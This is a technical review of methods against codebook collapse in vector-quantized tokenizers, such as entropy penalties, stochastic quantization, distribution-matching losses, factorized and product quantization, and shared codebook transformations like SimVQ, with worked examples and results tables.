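| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 | −0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Confident, balanced choices score best, and undecided choices score no better than collapse onto one code. The diversity loss alone is the same for undecided choices as for confident, balanced ones.

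The penalty is minus the mutual information between the outputs and the codes, which measures how many bits of information the code gives about the output. If every choice is certain, the confidence term vanishes and only the entropy of the code frequencies remains. *A Theoretically-Grounded Codebook for Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) derives its loss this way. *Regularized Vector Quantization for Tokenized Image Synthesis* (2023) instead penalises the divergence between the code frequencies and a uniform distribution. This divergence is $\log K$ minus the entropy of the frequencies, so minimising it also raises that entropy.

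A batch of $N$ outputs can reveal at most $\log_2 N$ bits in this sense. MAGVIT-v2 has 262,144 codes, or 18 bits, and its image tokenizer trains on batches of 256 images with 256 tokens each, for a total of 65,536 tokens. The penalty therefore can't fall below −16 bits on any one batch, and the model can use the full codebook only if different batches use different codes. The weight on the penalty starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1 over the first 2,000 steps.

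*Open-MAGVIT2* (2024) reports 100% usage of 262,144 codes with this penalty. Its codes form a fixed grid. This design, called lookup-free quantization, depends heavily on the penalty. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and Shi measured 0.8% usage for such a grid of 16,384 codes without the penalty and 100% with it. For a VQGAN-style network with a learned codebook of the same size, the penalty raised usage only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

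The gradient may explain this. The entropy pushes a rare code's score by an amount roughly proportional to $p \log p$, where $p$ is the code's probability, and this goes to zero as $p$ does. A code with a probability of one in ten billion gets a push of about two billionths. If the probabilities depend on distance, a stranded code in a learned codebook has a similarly tiny probability, so the penalty can even out the use of codes already near the outputs but can hardly bring back the others.

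### Choosing codes at random, then less at random

Nearest-neighbour lookup never picks the second-nearest code, however close the contest. If the quantizer draws codes at random, in proportion to their probabilities, the runners-up also receive updates. Wav2vec 2.0 does this with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds a random number $n_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$ to the score $l_v$ of each code, with $u_v$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and picks the code with the highest total. A code with a probability of 1% then wins 1% of the time. For the backward pass, the network uses the gradient of

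$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big((l_v + n_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((l_k + n_k)/\tau\big)},$$

so that all the codes share the signal. The temperature $\tau$ controls how widely. If two codes have totals of 2 and 1, their shares are 62% and 38% at $\tau = 2$, and 99.995% and 0.005% at $\tau = 0.1$.

Baevski and colleagues start $\tau$ at 2 and multiply it by 0.999995 at every update, down to a minimum of 0.5 for the smaller network and 0.1 for the larger. It takes about 277,000 updates to reach 0.5 and 599,000 to reach 0.1, and the longest training run lasted 600,000. Lowering the temperature concentrates the gradient but doesn't make the choice less random, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is highest. The choice becomes less random only if the scores move further apart.

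In the stochastically quantized VAE of Takida, Shibuya and colleagues (2022), in *SQ-VAE*, the randomness itself shrinks. In its Gaussian version, with a single noise level, the probability of code $k$ is

$$P(e_k \mid z) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|z-e_k\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|z-e_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is a trainable parameter. *HQ-VAE* (2024) identifies this as the main difference from a 2017 method that also drew codes according to their squared distance. Suppose two codes lie at squared distances of 1 and 2 from an output. The closer code is chosen 51% of the time at $\sigma^2 = 10$, 62% at $\sigma^2 = 1$, and 99.3% at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

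Takida and colleagues found that the choice of code was random early in training and gradually became deterministic without a schedule. They call this self-annealing and report that their model used its codebook better than the VQ-VAE did, without needing restarts or the other usual remedies. The choice probably becomes less random because a decoder can rebuild an input more exactly when the code it receives is close to the encoder output, so reducing the noise helps training once the codes are well placed.

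Fang and colleagues write that random choice still leaves usage low when the codebook is large, and Zeng and Shi write that it gives poorer reconstructions. Codes used only because of the noise can also drop out of use when the noise ends, as happened with DALL-E's tokenizer.

*Soft Convex Quantization* avoids randomness by replacing each encoder output with a weighted mixture of codes, so one output can update several codes. The decoder needs the weights as well as the indices, so a mixture cannot replace a single token that a language model can take as input or predict.

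### Matching the codes to the encoder outputs

A loss can also act on the codes' positions without going through the choice of code at all. Fang and colleagues treat the encoder outputs and the codes as two clouds of points and penalise the distance between the clouds. They assume that both are Gaussian, so that a mean and a covariance matrix, which records the spread in every direction, describe each one completely. The quadratic Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud has to move to become the other, then has an exact formula:

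$$L_W = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)}.$$

$\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and covariance of the outputs, $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are those of the codes, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For outputs with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and codes with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the loss is about 3.04.

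Every code counts towards $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$, so the gradient reaches dead codes however far they are from the encoder outputs. Under plain gradient descent, $L_W$ can shift, stretch and tilt the codebook as a whole but can't rearrange the codes within it, which the ordinary codebook loss still does. In the 2026 version of the method, Fang and colleagues send the gradient of $L_W$ only to the codebook, so it doesn't force the encoder to produce Gaussian outputs.

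They trained VQ-VAEs on ImageNet with 256 tokens per image.

| Codes | Codebook training | Usage | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | Gradient update | 2.5% | 361 | 0.0294 |
| 16,384 | EMA update | 14.5% | 1,862 | 0.0267 |
| 16,384 | Gradient update and $L_W$ | 100% | 15,539 | 0.0242 |
| 100,000 | Gradient update | 0.4% | 337 | 0.0295 |
| 100,000 | EMA update | 3.0% | 2,170 | 0.0257 |
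| 100,000 | Gradient update and $L_W$ | 100% | 93,265 | 0.0223 |

At 16,384 codes, the matching loss raised the entropy by about 3 bits per token over EMA and lowered the reconstruction loss by 9%. The ImageNet-trained network also used 99.2% of its codes on photographs of faces, compared with 12.5% for EMA. In a test on the face photographs, usage reached 100% at a loss weight of 0.01, and results stayed stable up to a weight of 1. One pass through a quantizer with 100,000 codes took 0.77 seconds with the matching loss, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary update and 1.50 for EMA.

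These networks each had their own encoder, so some of the difference may come from the encoders. To remove this effect, Fang and colleagues took the encoder and decoder of VAR, an image generator that represents each picture at several scales, and trained different 8,192-code quantizers on identical encoder outputs. The mean squared quantization error was 0.309 for the ordinary update, 0.312 for EMA and 0.240 with the matching loss. After the decoder had trained for five epochs to adapt, rFID was 1.30, 1.15 and 0.83, respectively.

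### What if the outputs are not Gaussian?

Fang and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption on 409,600 encoder outputs from face photographs. Each output is a list of eight numbers, and they compared the distribution at each of the eight positions with a Gaussian. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the best position scored 0.9988 and the worst scored above 0.979, with most of the deviation in the extreme values. This supports the assumption for faces, which are a narrow kind of image.

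They also tested a case where the assumption fails. The simulated outputs formed two clumps, centred at $+\zeta$ and $-\zeta$ in every coordinate, and $\zeta$ rose from 0 to 4. As the clumps separated, usage fell and the quantization error grew, because the loss can be zero even when the codes and outputs are distributed differently. In one dimension at $\zeta = 4$, for example, the outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 4.1, and a single Gaussian cloud of codes with the same mean and standard deviation gives a loss of exactly zero. But about 19% of those codes lie within 1 of zero, where only about 0.1% of the outputs are.

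Their alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), makes no assumption about shape:

$$L_{\text{MMD}} = S_{zz} - 2\,S_{ze} + S_{ee},$$

where $S_{zz}$ is the average similarity between two of the $N$ encoder outputs, $S_{ze}$ that between an output and one of the $K$ codes, and $S_{ee}$ that between two codes. The similarity score is high for vectors close together and low for vectors far apart. Lowering the loss draws codes towards outputs and pushes codes away from each other. MMD did better on the two clumps, but it compares all pairs of vectors, so its cost grows with the square of $N + K$. On real images it bought more even use and little else. With 8,192 codes in the VAR network, perplexity was 7,539 for MMD and 6,518 for the Gaussian loss, while rFID after 15 epochs of decoder training was 0.75 and 0.73.

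### Transporting quantiles

Zeng and Shi replaced the trained codebook with one that a small network computes. Their method, FlowVQ, learns a map from a standard Gaussian distribution to the distribution of encoder outputs, then applies that map to a fixed set of evenly spaced codes.

1. Before training, spread $K$ points evenly through a $d$-dimensional cube and convert them into points of a Gaussian cloud, so that each stands for about $1/K$ of its probability. These points never change.
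2. While the autoencoder trains, train a second network to carry random Gaussian points to encoder outputs. It learns a velocity for every position and moment, from straight paths $(1-t)z_0 + t z_1$ that join a Gaussian point $z_0$ to an output $z_1$.
3. Every 1,000 steps, move the fixed points along these velocities. Their end positions are the new codebook.
4. Send 50 extra points per code through the same map and run a few rounds of k-means on them, starting from the new codes.

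An optional fifth part also applies the ordinary codebook loss between updates. The second network has 0.2 million weights, compared with 47 million in the CIFAR-10 autoencoder.

Suppose the outputs are single positive numbers whose density falls off as $e^{-x}$, and there are four codes. Transport places the codes at the medians of the four equal-probability quarters, which are 0.13, 0.47, 0.98 and 2.08. Nearest-neighbour lookup puts the borders halfway between the codes, so the codes receive 26%, 26%, 27% and 22% of the outputs. The shares are not exactly equal because transport sets only the positions of the codes, and lookup still assigns each output to the nearest one. The k-means rounds then move the codes towards lower error, which in one dimension makes their use less even.

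On CIFAR-10, with 16,384 codes of 14 numbers each, FlowVQ used every code and used them almost equally often, with an entropy of 13.97 bits out of a possible 14. Its rFID was 1.40, compared with 1.65 for the VQGAN-style network that used 2.8% of its codes. Adding the two-part entropy penalty lowered FlowVQ's rFID only to 1.39. On ImageNet, its rFID was 1.48, compared with 2.19 for LlamaGen, which has the same number of codes and tokens but a different encoder and training.

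Zeng and Shi also tokenized robot movements with 2,048 codes. A VQ-VAE initialized with k-means used all the codes at first but 10.9% by the end of training, while FlowVQ used all of them throughout. FlowVQ's error was 9% lower, a modest gain given that it used nine times as many codes. It took about 16% longer to train, and codebook updates accounted for nearly all of the extra time.

### When even use costs accuracy

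A loss that rewards equal use of codes can fail to minimize error, because data is rarely evenly distributed. DeSieno's conscience mechanism had the same problem. If 90% of the patches in a set of telescope images are nearly identical empty sky, equal use of 1,000 codes gives 900 of them to the sky and leaves 100 for everything else.

The argument that even code use and low quantization error converge in many dimensions assumes that the clusters of encoder outputs have similar spread. If the outputs have eight dimensions and sky patches vary a hundredth as much as the others in each, Gersho's formula gives the sky only about four codes. Because an entropy penalty trains the encoder as well as the codebook, training can also lower the penalty by amplifying the noise in the sky patches until they fill 900 codes.

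Zeng and Shi's comparison with OptVQ, a 2024 method, gives this objection some support. OptVQ assigns each batch of outputs to codes through a transport plan that gives every code the same total share. With 1,024 codes on CIFAR-10, it used all of them almost equally but had a worse rFID (3.42) than the VQGAN-style network (2.40), which left more than half its codes dead.

The gap was much wider for crystal structures, which were encoded with 8,192 codes. A reconstruction counted as a success if a standard program matched it to the original crystal.

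| Method | Codes in use | Crystals matched |
|---|---|---|
| OptVQ, k-means start, default setting | 7,110 | 17.9% |
| OptVQ, k-means start, smoother transport plan | 1,311 | 53.3% |
| VQ-VAE, k-means start | 3,192 | 78.4% |
| FlowVQ | 7,178 | 90.8% |

OptVQ matched three times as many crystals in the setting that used far fewer codes. But FlowVQ used about as many codes as OptVQ's default setting and performed best, so using many codes did not itself cause the failure. Zeng and Shi blame OptVQ's rescaling of its distances for every batch, which distorts them.

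*UniCode²* (2025) defends the entropy reward with an inequality. If $y$ is a label for the content, such as the kind of object in a picture, and $v$ is the token, then

$$I(y; v) = H(v) - H(v \mid y) \le H(v).$$

A token can't carry more information about the content than its own entropy, so a codebook with low entropy limits what any later network can learn from its tokens. But raising the entropy doesn't always add information about the content. For example, splitting empty sky into 900 codes raises $H(v)$ and $H(v \mid y)$ by the same amount, so $I(y; v)$ doesn't change.

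*Task-Specific Audio Coding for Machines* (2025) leaves code use uneven and saves bits afterwards by giving frequent codes shorter bit strings. In the eight-code example with four dead codes, a token then takes 1.75 bits on average instead of 3. This saves storage but doesn't improve the reconstruction, since the four dead codes still don't represent anything.

A small active codebook may even help in some uses. In the wav2vec-C experiments, a codebook trained by k-means used less than 1% of the code combinations but was more robust on noisy test recordings than the version that used all of them.

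Text tokens are also used very unevenly. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026) measured the entropy of the first token in three million passages, using the tokenizer of the Llama language models. It was 60.5% of the maximum for the vocabulary of about 32,000, or about 9 bits, which is the entropy of roughly 530 equally common tokens. The first token of an image, from a tokenizer with a constant codebook size, had 97.1% of its maximum entropy.

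## Looking codes up in fewer dimensions and by direction only (from 2021)

Restarts, entropy penalties and matching losses all leave the nearest-neighbour comparison as it was. Yu and colleagues changed the comparison itself in ViT-VQGAN, a version of VQGAN whose encoder and decoder are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their encoder produces 768 numbers for each patch of the image, and their lookup, which they call factorized, compares vectors in a much smaller space:

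1. A trained linear layer reduces the 768 numbers to a short vector, 32 numbers long in the default network.
2. The quantizer scales this vector and all the codes, which are equally short, to length 1 and picks the nearest code.
3. A second linear layer expands the chosen code back to 768 numbers for the decoder.

There are still 8,192 codes, so a token can carry up to 13 bits. Each batch updates the second linear layer, which changes the vectors the decoder receives for all the codes. But in the lower-dimensional space where the lookup happens, still only the chosen codes move.

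Yu and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 500,000 steps and varied the length of the short vector.

| Numbers per code | Usage | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4% | 3.68 |
| 128 | 14% | 2.77 |
| 64 | 37% | 2.50 |
| 32 | 96% | 1.55 |
| 16 | 95% | 1.50 |
| 8 | 96% | 1.52 |
| 4 | 96% | 3.68 |

These are the per-batch averages described earlier, so some of the missing codes may have been rare rather than dead. Even so, cutting each code from 256 numbers to 32 brought most of the codebook into use and more than halved rFID.

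The last row shows the method's limit. The network with four numbers per code used about 7,900 codes per batch, so each of its tokens could carry about 4.5 more bits than those of the network that used about 330 codes of 256 numbers, but it rebuilt images no better.

Looking codes up in fewer dimensions doesn't guarantee high codebook usage. When the researchers replaced the transformers with a convolutional network, usage fell to 63% and rFID rose to 2.26.

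### Choosing by direction

Scaling to length 1 fixes both length terms in the squared distance at 1. If $u$ is the scaled encoder output, $v_j$ is a scaled code and $\theta_j$ is the angle between them, then

$$\|u - v_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_j.$$

When encoder outputs and codes are scaled to unit length, the nearest code is the one at the smallest angle to the output, whatever its original length. For example, take an encoder output at (1, 0) and codes at (3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The first code points in the same direction as the output, but its squared distance is 4, against 0.5 for the second, so ordinary lookup picks the second. After scaling, the squared distances are 0 and 0.59, so lookup picks the first.

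Starting with short codes helped Łańcucki and colleagues, but that advantage is lost as the chosen codes grow, whereas scaling codes and encoder outputs to the same length works throughout training. Scaling also removes one kind of encoder drift, because outputs that change only in length keep their codes. Outputs that change direction can still move away from a code.

Removing the normalization from ViT-VQGAN lowered codebook usage to 2% and raised rFID to 5.44, the worst result in the comparison. The network with 256 numbers per code had normalization but still used only 4% of its codes. ViT-VQGAN therefore needed both normalization and fewer numbers per code to use more than a small fraction of its codebook.

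### Why fewer dimensions help

A fixed number of codes covers a space more thinly as the number of dimensions grows. If 8,192 codes form a regular grid, they provide $8{,}192^{1/d}$ levels along each of $d$ axes, which is about 20 levels in 3 dimensions, 3 in 8 dimensions and 1.15 in 64. In 64 dimensions, a codebook a hundred times larger would provide only 1.24 levels per axis, and two levels per axis would take $2^{64}$ codes, or about 18 billion billion.

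Thin coverage leads to dead codes because a code near the middle of the data is then the nearest code to most outputs, leaving few for the others. Suppose that the encoder outputs form a Gaussian cloud and that the 8,192 codes start as random draws from the same cloud, so none starts in a bad place. Suppose also that one code is chosen for outputs from all sides and moves to their mean, at the centre. In 32 dimensions, an output at a typical distance from the centre has on average about 26 other codes closer to it than the central one, which is therefore almost never chosen. In 64 dimensions the average is about 0.4, and the central code is chosen for roughly two thirds of such outputs. In 128 dimensions it is chosen for practically all of them.

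Usage also fell sharply between 32 and 64 numbers per code in ViT-VQGAN. The close match is probably partly luck, since real outputs are not Gaussian and this network compares vectors only by direction.

The argument does not explain why only 2% of codes were used at 32 numbers per code without normalization. Bad starting values or drift in the length of the outputs could account for that. The argument also assumes the data fills all its dimensions, but *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) reports that the 512-number vectors in the speech codec WavTokenizer vary in only about 4 effective dimensions.

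Long codes can also stay in use if training keeps reviving dead ones. Using their data-based initialization and restarts, Reyhanian and Wiskott tried code lengths from 8 to 128 numbers. Of these, 8 worked best and 128 worst, and quality dropped sharply below 8. But with 8,192 codes, the signal-to-noise ratio was 35.3 decibels at 8 numbers and 35.1 at 128, a much smaller gap than in ViT-VQGAN.

### Splitting the vector into chunks

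Product quantization also does each lookup in fewer dimensions, but it keeps every dimension of the encoder output. It splits the output vector into chunks and gives each chunk its own small codebook, so each vector gets several indices instead of one.

Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables*, used this against codebook collapse in a machine translation system. To keep the total number of bits the same, they gave each of $n$ chunks a codebook of

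$$K' = 2^{(\log_2 K)/n} = K^{1/n}$$

codes. A codebook of 65,536 codes becomes two codebooks of 256, or four of 16. In a second version, they replaced the chunks with fixed random projections of the whole vector to fewer dimensions, three years before Yu and colleagues trained such a projection.

Splitting each vector into chunks with their own smaller codebooks helps because each code moves more often, not because there are more levels per axis. One codebook of 65,536 codes in 64 dimensions and two codebooks of 256 codes in 32 dimensions each both provide $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, levels per axis. But if a batch contains 8,192 encoder outputs, at most one in eight of the 65,536 codes can receive an update, while each codebook of 256 receives a chunk from every output, or 32 per code on average. A code that moves at every step can follow a drifting encoder, and the wider spacing of codes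 in a small codebook also protects them against drift.

Later work usually keeps the small codebooks at a fixed size and adds more of them, which adds levels per axis but also bits. Zavadski, Tatsch and Rother (2025), in *Product-Quantised Image Representation for High-Quality Image Synthesis*, replaced only the quantizer in VQGAN and trained on ImageNet with vectors of 4 to 256 numbers. Longer vectors made the images worse and code usage less even with a single codebook, but they improved the images when the vectors were split into chunks. Quality improved with the number of chunks until each chunk held about two numbers, and depended only weakly on the size of the codebooks. The best network had 512 codes per chunk and an rFID of 0.036.

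That score is far better than any in the ViT-VQGAN table, but the network also uses far more bits. It cuts a vector of 64 numbers into 32 pairs, with 512 codes for each pair, which takes 288 bits per position, compared with 14 for a single codebook of 16,384 codes. Zavadski and colleagues accept the larger size because they feed the result to a diffusion model, an image generator that works on the vectors directly. A language model would have to predict 32 indices for every position, or choose from $512^{32}$ combinations.

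The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* describes product quantization as only a partial remedy, since each small codebook can still collapse. Even when usage is high in every codebook, some combinations of codes can go unused, as happened in wav2vec 2.0.

Product quantization and factorized lookup work together. Gu and Diao cut each frame of speech into chunks, project every chunk to a few dimensions, scale it and its codes to length 1, and project the winner back:

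$$z_q^{(m)} = W_{\text{out}}^\top\, \arg\min_{c_j \in C_m} \big\|W_{\text{in}}^\top z_e^{(m)} - c_j\big\|_2,$$

where $z_e^{(m)}$ is chunk $m$ and $C_m$ is its codebook. Their high entropy efficiency therefore comes from a combination of methods, and their experiments don't separate the three. Several image tokenizers of 2025 also split the vector into groups with a codebook each, according to *WeTok* (2025).

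### What a narrow lookup leaves out

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAEVQ* that compressing the encoder's space makes it easier to quantize but limits what the network can express, especially with a large codebook. They are criticizing quantizers with a fixed grid of codes, but the objection applies equally to a projection from 768 numbers to 8.

The objection is too strong if taken literally, because a decoder can learn a different output for each of 8,192 codes, and 8,192 distinct points fit on a line. The difficulty is in the encoder, which has to arrange all the image patches in a few dimensions so that patches with similar content end up close together. With four numbers per code, ViT-VQGAN's encoder evidently could not do this well.

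In *VQRAE*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) quantized the output of image encoders that other groups had already trained to recognise the content of pictures. They kept the encoder frozen in the first stage of training, so it couldn't adapt to the codebook. They report that short codes could make the codebook collapse or keep training from converging, and that codes had to be at least as long as the encoder's vectors. With 1,536 numbers per code, they reached 100% usage for codebooks of about 4,000 to 16,000 codes, helped by a shared matrix that moves all the codes together.

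This is the opposite of the ViT-VQGAN result, probably in large part because the encoder is frozen. A trainable encoder can learn to fit the important information into eight numbers, but with a frozen encoder only the projection can adapt, and it has to discard most of what the encoder provides. The shared matrix also weakens the case against long codes, and *SNCE* (2026) names two other methods that keep long codes in use.

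Choosing codes by direction also works when they have many dimensions, but discarding their length makes reconstruction worse. *dRAE* (2026) tested the effect of vector length by scaling the outputs of a pretrained image encoder to length 1. A language model that answers questions about pictures then scored 81.1 instead of 82.2 on one benchmark. A decoder that rebuilds the pictures got much worse, with its rFID rising from 4.62 to 9.57. Direction seems to carry most of the content, while length carries detail that the decoder needs.

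Its quantizer therefore chooses codes by angle alone but passes the chosen code to the decoder at its full, learned length. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time:

| Choice of code | Codebook loss | Commitment loss | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance | Distance | 3.59 |
| Angle | Distance | Distance | 3.31 |
| Angle | Angle | Distance | 3.02 |
| Angle | Angle | Angle | 12.7 |

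In the last row, the quantizer's loss no longer controls length, and training becomes slow and unstable. The commitment loss must still measure distance to keep the lengths of the encoder's projected outputs and the codes compatible.

*dRAE* reports more than 90% usage with 65,536 codes of 1,152 numbers each. A version that chose codes by distance used about 6,000 per batch, while one that chose by angle used more than 12,000. Both versions pass their codes through a shared matrix, so the difference in usage between them comes from the switch to angle, but the matrix may account for part of the 90%. With 131,072 codes, the full system reached an rFID of 0.42.

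In a further experiment, the researchers trained the codebook with a language model as one of its decoders. Choosing codes by angle was no longer enough to keep them in use, so the researchers had to add an entropy penalty.

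## Moving all codes together: shared transformations and pretrained features (from 2023)

The shared matrix that helped VQRAE and *dRAE* keep long codes in use is one case of a wider idea. Instead of storing each code as an independent vector, the network computes all of them with one function:

$$e_j = f_\phi(c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is a stored vector and the weights $\phi$ are the same for every code. The codebook loss still measures only the gap between an encoder output and its chosen code. But reducing that gap changes $\phi$, and every code depends on $\phi$, so an unchosen code moves as well, by approximately

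$$\Delta e_j \approx \frac{\partial f_\phi(c_j)}{\partial \phi}\,\Delta\phi.$$

Encoder outputs drift together because they share the encoder's weights, and codes produced by a shared function also move together. However, the codes don't necessarily move in the same way as the encoder outputs. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues considered a penalty that would align the two movements, but judged that it would require far too much computation. In their experiments, the ordinary codebook loss was enough to keep nearly all codes active.

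### One shift and one scale

Huh and colleagues used the simplest version in 2023, which they call affine reparameterization:

$$e_j = m + s \odot c_j.$$

The vectors $m$ and $s$, shared by all codes, hold one shift and one scale for each dimension, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. Both vectors can be learned by gradient descent or set from running averages of the encoder outputs' mean and spread.

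The example with codes A, B and C from the first section shows the effect. After the encoder outputs had moved down two squares, C was left behind at (1.5, 3.5), and its former output at (1, 1) was closer to A. The average gap between the five outputs and their chosen codes is (0.1, −1.4). If $m$ moves by that amount, C lands at (1.6, 2.1) and A at (0.6, −1.4). The output is then 1.3 squares from C and 2.4 from A, so C is again its nearest code.

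Huh and colleagues tested the method in three image classifiers with 1,024 codes initialized with k-means. They compared it with a restart rule that overwrites any code unused for 20 training steps.

| Network | Ordinary update: perplexity, accuracy | Shared shift and scale | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.2, 47.2% | 648.1, 55.7% | 657.6, 54.4% |
| ResNet18 | 32.4, 64.1% | 300.0, 70.4% | 334.5, 68.1% |
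| Small vision transformer | 112.9, 48.6% | 299.0, 52.8% | 598.8, 54.4% |

The shared shift and scale did about as well as restarts without overwriting any codes. It helped much less in an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, where it raised perplexity from 14.0 to only 69.5, while restarts raised it to 109.8. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that full codebook usage remains difficult to reach. Like the matching loss of Fang and colleagues, a shared shift and scale can't rearrange the codes within the cloud, which still requires the individual $c_j$ to be chosen.

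### A codebook taken from a pretrained model

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000*, stopped training the individual codes altogether. Their method, VQGAN-LC, works as follows:

1. Run the training images through CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, and collect its features for patches of each image.
2. Cluster the features with k-means into 100,000 groups and store the cluster centres. These never change.
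3. Train one linear layer, the projector, that maps every centre to a code of eight numbers. The codebook loss now trains the projector.

VQGAN-LC kept more than 99% of its codes in use throughout training on ImageNet. The paper compares it with two other versions of VQGAN that have the same encoder and decoder. VQGAN-FC uses the factorized lookup of Yu and colleagues, and VQGAN-EMA uses the EMA update. The table gives rFID.

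| Codes | VQGAN-FC | VQGAN-EMA | VQGAN-LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.82 | 4.93 | 4.97 |
| 16,384 | 4.29 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| 50,000 | 4.96 | 3.88 | 2.75 |
| 100,000 | 4.65 | 3.46 | 2.62 |

The method gave no advantage with 1,024 codes. Its lead grew with codebook size because the other two networks did not improve beyond 16,384 codes. The VQGAN-FC baseline may be weak, since it used only 11.2% of 16,384 codes, while other groups have reached nearly full usage with factorized lookup and eight numbers per code.

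Yang and colleagues object that models such as CLIP, which learn from natural images, may work poorly on other material, such as medical scans, and that they require extra computation. The comparison above can't show whether the pretrained features matter, because VQGAN-LC differs from the other networks in both its features and its projector.

### One linear layer on random vectors

SimVQ, which a different group published later in 2024, separates the two. Zhu and colleagues fill the stored codebook $C$ with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, freeze it, and train only a square matrix $W$. With codes written as rows, code $j$ is $e_j = c_j W$. If the quantizer chooses code $k$ for the encoder output $z$, a gradient step on the codebook loss $\|z - c_k W\|^2$ gives

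$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, c_k^\top (z - c_k W),$$

with the factor of 2 absorbed into the learning rate $\eta$. Multiplying both sides by any stored vector $c_j$ gives the movement of that code:

$$\Delta e_j = \eta\,(c_j \cdot c_k)\,(z - e_k).$$

For the chosen code, $c_j \cdot c_k$ is the squared length of $c_k$, so the code moves towards $z$. Every other code moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on how closely its stored vector aligns with $c_k$. Only codes perpendicular to $c_k$ stay still.

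Suppose $W$ starts as the identity, $\eta$ is 0.1, the chosen code is (1, 0) and the output is (2, 0). The chosen code moves 0.1 to the right, and a code at (0.5, 1) moves 0.05 to the right. A code at (−1, 0) moves 0.1 to the left, away from the output. If each code consists of 128 random numbers, a typical unchosen code moves about 9% as far as the chosen one and is as likely to move away from the output as toward it. The useful effect comes from summing these updates over a batch, which stretches and rotates the whole cloud of codes until it resembles the cloud of outputs.

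Zhu and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 tokens each and 128 numbers per code. SimVQ used every code at all four codebook sizes, and rFID fell steadily:

| Codes | SimVQ rFID |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.67 |
| 8,192 | 2.98 |
| 65,536 | 2.24 |
| 262,144 | 1.99 |

At 65,536 codes, ordinary VQGAN had an rFID of 3.74, and VQGAN-LC, retrained in the same setting, reached 2.40. Random vectors did at least as well as CLIP features for reconstruction, which suggests that the shared map, rather than the pretrained features, keeps the codes in use.

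The method also worked for speech. WavTokenizer used all of its codes when it had 4,096, but only 68% when it had 8,192. With SimVQ in place of its quantizer, the same network used 99.4% of 8,192 codes and about 95% of 262,144.

On ImageNet, training $C$ and $W$ together still gave 100% usage, with an rFID of 2.31 instead of 2.24 with $C$ frozen. Freezing $C$ looks essential in a small demonstration by Zhu and colleagues with ten codes and two targets. When they trained both matrices there, the two codes nearest to the targets moved to them directly, the loss fell to almost nothing, and $W$ hardly changed, so the other eight codes stayed behind. Two codes were enough to match those targets, whereas a real batch contains tens of thousands of varied outputs that keep changing $W$.

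Zhu and colleagues also tracked the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions in which the codes can vary. It fell during training, and fell further with 262,144 codes than with 65,536. The network therefore seems to reduce the dimension of the lookup by itself, whereas in ViT-VQGAN the dimension is chosen in advance.

### When one linear layer is too weak

Chang and colleagues found that a linear map kept all of about 16,000 codes in use, but usage dropped sharply when they lowered the learning rate during training. They wanted to lower it because each update moves a code toward the encoder outputs from the previous step, and smaller steps make those outputs less out of date. With 262,000 codes, even a five-layer network applied to them failed to keep enough in use.

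Their replacement, VQBridge, lets the codes influence one another. It compresses each group of 16 codes into one vector, passes all these vectors through two transformer blocks, and expands each one back into 16 codes. The compression reduces the computation, since a codebook of 262,144 codes becomes 16,384 vectors. After training, the researchers keep only the finished codes, so the bridge adds no computation when the tokenizer is in use.

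The full system, FVQ, used all of its 16,384 codes of 256 numbers each and reached an rFID of 1.30 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels after 40 epochs, and 1.17 after 120. LlamaGen's tokenizer with codes of the same length had used 0.29% of them, with an rFID of 9.21. A better tokenizer also improved LlamaGen's generated images, lowering the FID of its 775-million-weight version from 3.39 to 2.07. (FID is the same score as rFID, computed on new images.)

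SimVQ's use of all 262,144 codes seems to contradict the finding that linear maps fail with codebooks of that size. The most likely reason for the difference is the learning rate, which the SimVQ experiments held constant. The codes in the two sets of experiments also had different lengths.

### The k-means objection

In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to linear maps. With a fixed encoder, free codes settle at a k-means solution, but a codebook of the form $CW$ with $C$ frozen usually can't reach one. In their one-dimensional example, $W$ is a single number $w$ that can only rescale the stored codes.

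Suppose the stored codes are 1 and 2 and the encoder outputs lie at 1 and 4. Multiplying both codes by $w$ keeps the larger one twice the smaller. The total squared error is lowest at $w = 1.8$, where the codes are 1.8 and 3.6 and the error is 0.8. Codes that could move independently would reach 1 and 4 with no error. Both codes are used in either case, so measuring usage would not detect the extra error.

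The restriction also applies in higher dimensions. A codebook of 65,536 codes with 128 numbers each contains about 8.4 million numbers, but $W$ has only 16,384 weights to position them.

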